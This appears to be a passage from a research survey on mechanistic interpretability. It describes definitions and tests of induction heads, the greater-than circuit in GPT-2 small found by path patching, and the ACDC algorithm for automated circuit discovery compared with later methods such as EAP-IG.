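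Elhage and colleagues define an induction head by its mechanism, which involves two heads working together. Suppose a text contains "A B" and later A again. In the first layer, a previous-token head records at B's position that the preceding token was A. In the second layer, the induction head at the later A uses this information to attend to B's position and copies B to the output. In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved that a one-layer transformer would need to be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to do this task.

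A later paper by Olsson and colleagues defines induction heads by their behavior, without specifying a mechanism. Researchers give a model a repeated sequence of random tokens and score each head on prefix matching and copying. Prefix matching is how much attention the head pays, when a token A appears again, to the token B that followed it the first time. Copying is how much the head's output raises B's logit compared with other tokens. Because the tokens are random, induction is one of the few strategies that can still predict the next one.

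Variengien had met many people who confused the two meanings and believed that researchers knew how induction heads work in large models. The behavioral scores can't establish how these heads work. He suspected that some heads do complicated things with natural text and fall back on induction when they have only random tokens to use. The circuit for indirect object identification provides some evidence. Four of its heads are in the top 10% on both scores, but two of them copy the final name to the output, while the other two act earlier, sending information to later heads.

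### Testing the mechanism

Even in a two-layer model, the mechanistic account is incomplete. In *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Redwood researchers tested it on an attention-only model with eight heads in each layer, two of which looked like induction heads. They used only positions whose current token was one for which induction tends to help. The model's loss there was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when they replaced the two heads' outputs with outputs from another text. Their percentages are shares of this 0.053 gap, so 0% means losing the induction heads' contribution, not guessing at random.

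An attention head has three inputs, and the researchers tested a claim about each. The query at the current position says what to look for, the keys at earlier positions are what it is compared with, and the values are what the head copies. In the simple account, queries and values come directly from the token embeddings, and keys come only from the previous-token head. The researchers then refined this account step by step:

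| Explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average attention pattern of every first-layer head | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads untouched for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead treats three of those heads as reading only the current token, for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
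| Also separates typical from atypical positions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The 91% explanation scores best but is the least specific, because it allows four heads to do whatever they normally do. The last two are more specific, and the researchers accepted a slightly lower score in return. The gain from using three tokens suggests that the heads match longer patterns, as in "X A B … X A". The final refinement accounts for cases such as quotation marks that occupy two tokens, near which the previous-token head often attends to a token other than the previous one.

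Before seeing the results, some researchers who wrote the induction heads paper guessed roughly how much the simple account would recover, so they hadn't considered it complete. Olah said the framework had always allowed for longer matches. He admitted that his team had misunderstood the induction heads in its own two-layer models because of a bug in a software library he wrote. But he distinguished between describing a component wrongly and finding that it does several unrelated jobs, and the percentages can't show which is the case. For example, if a supposed golden retriever detector turns out to respond to floppy ears on several breeds, the description was wrong, but the detector still does one thing. He thought Redwood's results refined the description of induction heads without showing that they do unrelated jobs, and the other commenter conceded this. Variengien was less sure whether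 the standard account was mostly right but missing details, or covered only a small part of what happens.

Fabien Roger raised another difficulty in *How do induction heads actually work in transformers*. A head has few dimensions for copying a token, 32 in the two-layer model he tested, yet induction is supposed to work for any pair of tokens. Roger inserted random pairs of tokens (A, B) into random text and measured how much more likely B became than in a shuffled version. Nearly every token showed a clear effect, but its size varied greatly. Tokens similar to B also became more likely, by about half as much. Neither of Roger's two detailed hypotheses about how the model might compress the information fit well. The post doesn't mention REMIX, so there is no basis for counting it as the program's work.

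More recent research supports the idea of longer matches. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Olah restates the behavior of an induction head as attending more to positions where the token before matches the current one, and also to positions where the token two back matches the previous one. In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025), researchers trained a simplified two-layer model on sequences in which each token depended on the two before it. The first-layer heads initially attended to everything equally. After a series of long plateaus and sudden jumps, one had learned to attend two tokens back, which enabled the model to match pairs.

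### Heads that the induction score misses

A reader of Variengien's post asked whether some heads might do something like induction on ordinary text but stay inactive on random tokens. Variengien had no confident answer, but described related evidence from REMIX, where participants had defined a measure of context sensitivity. For one head at a time, they replaced the distant part of the text in that head's input alone with text from a random other sequence, and measured how much the model's loss rose. A large rise means the head was using distant context in a way that mattered for the predictions.

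In GPT-2 small, they found heads that were sensitive to context by this measure but scored low as induction heads. Variengien said it was unclear what these heads do, and they may perform some kind of induction on natural text. He didn't name the heads, give their scores or say how far away text had to be to count as distant. He expected the work to be public soon, but no matching publication is easy to find, so his comment remains the main source.

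*A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, a SERI MATS project from outside REMIX that Nanda supervised, shows that a head can do different things in different parts of the same text. The model is given a Python function and then its documentation, which lists the function's arguments in order, and has to predict the next argument's name. In the function definition, head 1.4, in the second layer, moves information about an argument to the comma after it, much like a previous-token head. In the documentation, it finds the most recently listed argument, as an induction head would.

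The researchers checked this with short prompts made up of a special token, three words, and the special token again. From the second appearance, an induction head should attend to the first of the three words and a previous-token head to the last. When the special token was "param", head 1.4 behaved like an induction head. With a comma, it mostly attended to the comma itself and the few tokens before it. With most ordinary words, such as "lemon", it attended only to the start marker and seemed inactive. The current token didn't fully determine the head's role, because adding an equals sign before the second comma made the head act like an induction head again.

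The researchers acknowledged gaps in the circuit. With only the circuit's eight heads intact, the model chose the right argument 42% of the time, compared with 56% for the full model and 17% by chance. Adding three more heads raised this to 58%. Removing two heads from the full model raised its accuracy to 72%, so some components had been lowering its accuracy. Head 1.4 also fits poorly with Olah's view that most induction heads mainly do one thing, though it is only one head in one small model.

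Heads that do perform induction can also differ from one another. Saanum (2025), in *Not induction heads created equal*, studied the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B on sequences in which a token had occurred several times with different successors. Some heads preferred the most recent successor and others the first. A few used the context before each occurrence to pick the successor that was likely to come next.

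## The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small and the automated search for circuits

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) gives the most detailed explanation published from REMIX. It studies how GPT-2 small, an ordinary transformer, completes a span of years. The MLP layers, which attention-only models lack, perform most of the computation for this task. The paper is also the clearest case of participants publishing their own REMIX research. Hanna and Liu state in a footnote that they did the work as part of REMIX, and the acknowledgements credit the program with "many of the ideas, techniques, and collaborations behind this paper". Variengien, then an intern at Redwood, supervised.

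### Completing a span of years

A model should complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Hanna and colleagues generated 10,000 sentences of this form, using 120 nouns such as "siege" and "pilgrimage". They left out years that are normally a single GPT-2 token, such as 1700, because "17" and "00" would never appear as consecutive tokens in ordinary text.

Their main measure was the probability difference,

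$$\sum_{y>s} p_y \;-\; \sum_{y\le s} p_y$$

where $s$ is the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ is the probability of the two-digit ending $y$. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7%, and its top prediction was always valid. A model could score well by always answering 99, so they also measured how sharply the probabilities rise at the start year. This second measure, cutoff sharpness, is the probability of the year just after the start year minus that of the year just before it. It averaged 6.0%.

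### Tracing the circuit with path patching

Path patching changes what one component sends to another along chosen connections and leaves the rest of the model alone. For this task it works as follows:

1. Make a second copy of each sentence in which the start year ends in 01, so that 1732 becomes 1701.
2. Choose a component and a path from it to the output, such as the direct connection from the MLP in layer 10 (MLP 10) to the logits.
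3. Run the model on the original sentence, but send along that path what the component computes on the 1701 sentence. MLP 10 still sends its normal output to layer 11.
4. Measure how far the probability difference falls. A component that normally favors years after 32 now favors years after 01, so the model makes more mistakes.

Hanna and colleagues first did this for the direct connection from each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs to the logits. The largest effects came from the last four MLPs (8 to 11) and one head in layer 9. But an MLP takes input only from its own position, and the start year is several tokens back, so something else must carry information about the year to the end of the sentence.

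They therefore worked backwards through the MLPs. For example, to find out what reaches the output through MLP 10, they patched two routes at once, one from MLP 10 straight to the logits and the other through MLP 11. MLPs 10 and 11 relied mostly on earlier MLPs. MLP 9 also relied on the layer 9 head, and MLP 8 on six heads in layers 5 to 8. The resulting circuit has seven heads and four MLPs.

To test the circuit, they gave the original sentences only to the paths in it and the 01 sentences to everything else. The probability difference was 72.7%, which the paper reports as 89.5% of the original (the rounded figures give 89.0%). When they gave the circuit the 01 sentences and everything else the original sentences, the difference fell to −36.6%. A longer version of the circuit, which starts from the input tokens and adds the first four MLPs and three heads in the first layer, produced a difference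 of 71.5%.

### What the heads and MLPs do

The heads attend to the start year and copy it to the end of the sentence. Hanna and colleagues checked this with the logit lens, which multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix to show how strongly it promotes each token in the vocabulary. The heads promoted the start year most strongly.

The MLPs then make the comparison. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of years after the start year, while MLP 11 favors roughly the next 50 years. MLP 8 affects the logits mostly through the later MLPs. Patching its direct connection to the logits lowered performance by 14%, compared with 39% for its indirect connections. For MLP 10, patching the direct connection lowered performance more (56%) than patching the indirect connections (16%).

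No single neuron can do the comparison, because the correct cutoff changes with the start year and a neuron's activation only scales the fixed pattern it adds to the logits. In MLP 10, most of the 3,072 neurons had little effect, and the ten most important together produced an imperfect version of greater-than.

It is less clear how the neurons get their information. The vectors entering the MLPs lie in order of start year, which suggested that the model uses a kind of number line. But removing the dimensions that showed this order had little effect on performance. Removing all the information about the year that a linear method could extract from the heads' output still left a probability difference of 64.7%. The ordering may therefore be only part of the mechanism, or incidental to it.

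### Other prompts

Hanna and colleagues next tested the circuit on other prompts that call for a larger number. It recovered 98.8% of performance when the sentence said that something "started in" one year and "ended in" another, and 88.9% when the sentence gave a price range. For a rising list of years it recovered only 67.8%, but adding one MLP and two heads raised this to 90.3%.

The circuit also produces wrong answers on some prompts. If a sentence says that a war *ended* in 1732 and *started* in 17–, the model should predict a smaller number, but it uses the same circuit to predict a larger one. For "1732 is smaller than 17", where the circuit would help, GPT-2 uses other components and repeats 32. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the mechanism lies somewhere between memorization and general arithmetic. The MLPs could store which years follow each start year, with the heads looking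 up the right entry.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, described such tests of the greater-than circuit as mostly qualitative, much as Hanna and colleagues had. They studied the indirect object identification circuit more closely, using sentences in which both names occur twice. The circuit did better than the whole model on these sentences, with a logit difference of 2.72 against 2.12, even though its supposed algorithm, which rules out the repeated name, should fail on them. This happened because the test had cut off the paths from every name except the wrong answer, so the circuit was almost certain to suppress that answer. The isolated greater-than circuit also beat the full model on one measure, with a cutoff sharpness of 8% against 6%. The reason may be different, but recovering most of a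 model's performance doesn't mean that a circuit behaves as it does inside the model.

### ACDC

Hanna and colleagues had to run many patching experiments and judge which effects were large enough to follow up. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* automates this step. It is more loosely linked to REMIX, through the program's support and an early prototype, though four of its five authors did part of the work at Redwood, according to a footnote.

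The algorithm, ACDC, needs a set of prompts, a corrupted version of each one and a threshold $\tau$. It starts with the whole model and removes connections as follows:

1. Begin at the output and work back towards the input, one component at a time.
2. For each connection into the component, replace what it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure the KL divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ, between the full model's predictions and those of the reduced model.
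4. If the divergence rises by less than $\tau$, leave the connection out permanently. Otherwise restore it.

If $G$ is the full model, $H$ the current circuit and $H_{\text{new}}$ the circuit without the connection, the rule for removing it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

Conmy and colleagues tested whether ACDC could recover the circuits that researchers had found by hand for greater-than, indirect object identification and docstrings. They also tested it on two small transformers compiled from known programs, and on induction without a reference circuit. They compared ACDC with Subnetwork Probing, which learns which components to keep, and with a method that ranks components using gradients.

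They scored each method, across a range of settings, on how well it separated the connections in the hand-found circuit from the rest, with 1 as a perfect score. On greater-than, ACDC scored 0.853, against 0.806 for Subnetwork Probing and 0.693 for the gradient method. It also came first on the other two language tasks. But when ACDC used the probability difference instead of KL divergence, its greater-than score fell to 0.461, while Subnetwork Probing scored 0.812.

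The abstract's best-known result comes from that weaker setting, at one threshold. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all in the hand-found circuit, and recovered all five types of component. However, Conmy and colleagues' version of that circuit has 262 connections, so the run found about a quarter of them. Many of the missing connections may be unimportant. Hanna and colleagues had not listed every connection, so Conmy and colleagues had to decide which ones to count.

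"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" describes several failures of ACDC. The algorithm tends to miss components that make the model worse at the task, such as heads that lower the correct name's logit. With a much lower threshold, it found some of these, along with heads that the original researchers had never reported. It also fails when either of two components is enough by itself, because it removes the first while the second still works and then keeps only the second. In one case, the order in which it tested connections changed the results. On the compiled transformers, it recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it used activations from corrupted inputs.

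### Weaker tests than causal scrubbing

Redwood had planned to require causal scrubbing for serious REMIX research, but neither paper uses the full test. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define path patching as a way to find which parts of a network matter, regardless of what those parts compute. The score for the greater-than circuit therefore supports the choice of heads and MLPs, but not the claim that the heads pass on the start year and the MLPs compare it. Causal scrubbing could test the first half of that claim by replacing the heads' outputs with those from any sentence whose start year has the same last two digits, such as one about a plague that began in 1432. Hanna and colleagues relied on attention patterns and the logit lens instead.

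Their replacements also came from a narrower set than causal scrubbing would use. Everything outside the circuit received the same sentence with only the start year changed to 01, so it still had the right noun and century. But the test was harsher than random replacement in one way, because a start year of 01 always pushes the model towards years that are too early.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues offer a stricter score for path patching. They compare the model's output $G(x)$ on each original input $x$ with the patched output $G_H(x,x')$, where $x'$ supplies the replacements. The proportion explained is

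$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\,\delta(G(x),\,G_H(x,x'))\,]}{\mathbb{E}\,[\,\delta(G(x),\,G(x'))\,]}$$

where $\delta$ measures the difference between two outputs. This difference is never negative, so errors can't cancel out as they can in an average of loss or probability difference. The simple account of induction heads scored 28.2%, where 0% again means losing the heads' contribution.

Conmy and colleagues present ACDC as a search through a small class of causal scrubbing explanations, in which a connection either matters completely, so that no replacement is allowed, or doesn't matter at all. This makes each test quick, whereas causal scrubbing needs far more computation as the number of paths grows. ACDC's usual measure, KL divergence, is never negative, so results from different prompts can't cancel out. But ACDC only proposes which connections matter, and someone still has to work out what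 the components do and test that explanation.

### Later methods and comparisons

Other researchers soon used ACDC to find a circuit in GPT-2 small that predicts "he" or "she" after a name. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) used it to look for the indirect object identification circuit in models designed to be more interpretable.

Its main drawback was the amount of computation it needed, since it runs the model again for every connection it tests. Conmy soon coauthored a faster alternative, edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the connections at once. The estimates can be poor. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle et al., 2025) compared this kind of estimate with exact patching for the MLPs of GPT-2 Large and found a correlation of only 0.006. The paper's own method, which replaces the gradients with a different rule for passing importance back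 through the network, reached 0.956. EAP-IG, a popular variant of EAP, keeps the gradients but calculates them at several steps between the corrupted and original inputs.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for such methods. EAP-IG did best on average across tasks and models. The main comparison includes neither ACDC nor the greater-than task, but the benchmark includes exact patching of each connection separately. Exact patching did best on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. It did much worse in a larger model, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, possibly because the researchers could only run it on fewer examples. It was too slow to run on the largest models.

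Two more recent papers compared methods for finding circuits on the greater-than task. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a reinforcement learning policy to remove connections, and compared it with ACDC and EAP-IG by how large a circuit each needed to reach 90% faithfulness, a score based on KL divergence. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, gave every method the same budget of 235 connections and measured how often the circuit predicted a valid year on new prompts.

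| Method | Connections needed (Khadka) | Runs of the model (Khadka) | Valid years with 235 connections (Geng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 84 | 4,383 | 98.69% |
| EAP-IG | 100 | None after scoring | 99.70% |
| EAP | – | – | 95.79% |
| Edge-level Subnetwork Probing | – | – | 99.79% |
| Learned policy | 464 | 2,529, plus training | – |
| Circuit found by hand | – | – | 99.67% |

The greater-than task no longer separates the better methods very well. Several score within about a point of the hand-found circuit. Khadka's sizes for EAP-IG are round numbers, so the gap between 84 and 100 may mean little. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also reports inconclusive results from comparing EAP-IG with a newer method on this task in GPT-2 XL.

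ACDC's advantage is clearer on harder tasks. In Khadka's comparison, it found the smallest sufficiently faithful circuit for nine of ten behaviors. For indirect object identification, it needed 211 connections, while EAP-IG needed at least 1,000. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar pattern on another task. In the four larger models tested, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the original accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept 2–15%.

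Other results are less favorable to ACDC. In *CircuitKIT* (2026), ACDC scored 0.21 and 0.04 on two measures of faithfulness for indirect object identification, compared with 1.00 and 0.88 for EAP, and required 24–133 times as much computation as the alternatives. ACDC is poorly suited to that test, which required a fixed number of components, because it selects connections and doesn't fix their number in advance. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) confirms that ACDC's circuits depend on the order in which it tests connections, so a single run may find one of several workable circuits.

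Geng and colleagues also tested the faithfulness score. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size and checked whether the one with the better score did worse on new prompts. This happened in 20.6% of pairs among ACDC's circuits for greater-than and three other tasks in pretrained models. In those pairs, the circuit with the better score was less than one percentage point worse on average.

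The errors were much larger when Geng and colleagues replaced activations with zeros. For edited versions of the greater-than circuit, the score then ranked the worse circuit higher in 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points. When they resampled activations from other prompts instead, it did so in 4.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 1.2 points. This fits Redwood's preference for resampling, but Geng and colleagues also used resampling to decide which circuit was better, so the comparison favors resampling.

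They then took 100 persistent errors and restored some of the full model's normal signals outside the circuits. For each case, they tried up to 50 restorations, looking for one that gave the better circuit the better score, including on new prompts. They found one in 96 cases, including 49 of the 50 that had used resampling. The result supports Nanda's suspicion that even resampling disturbs a model enough to distort the evaluation of an explanation.
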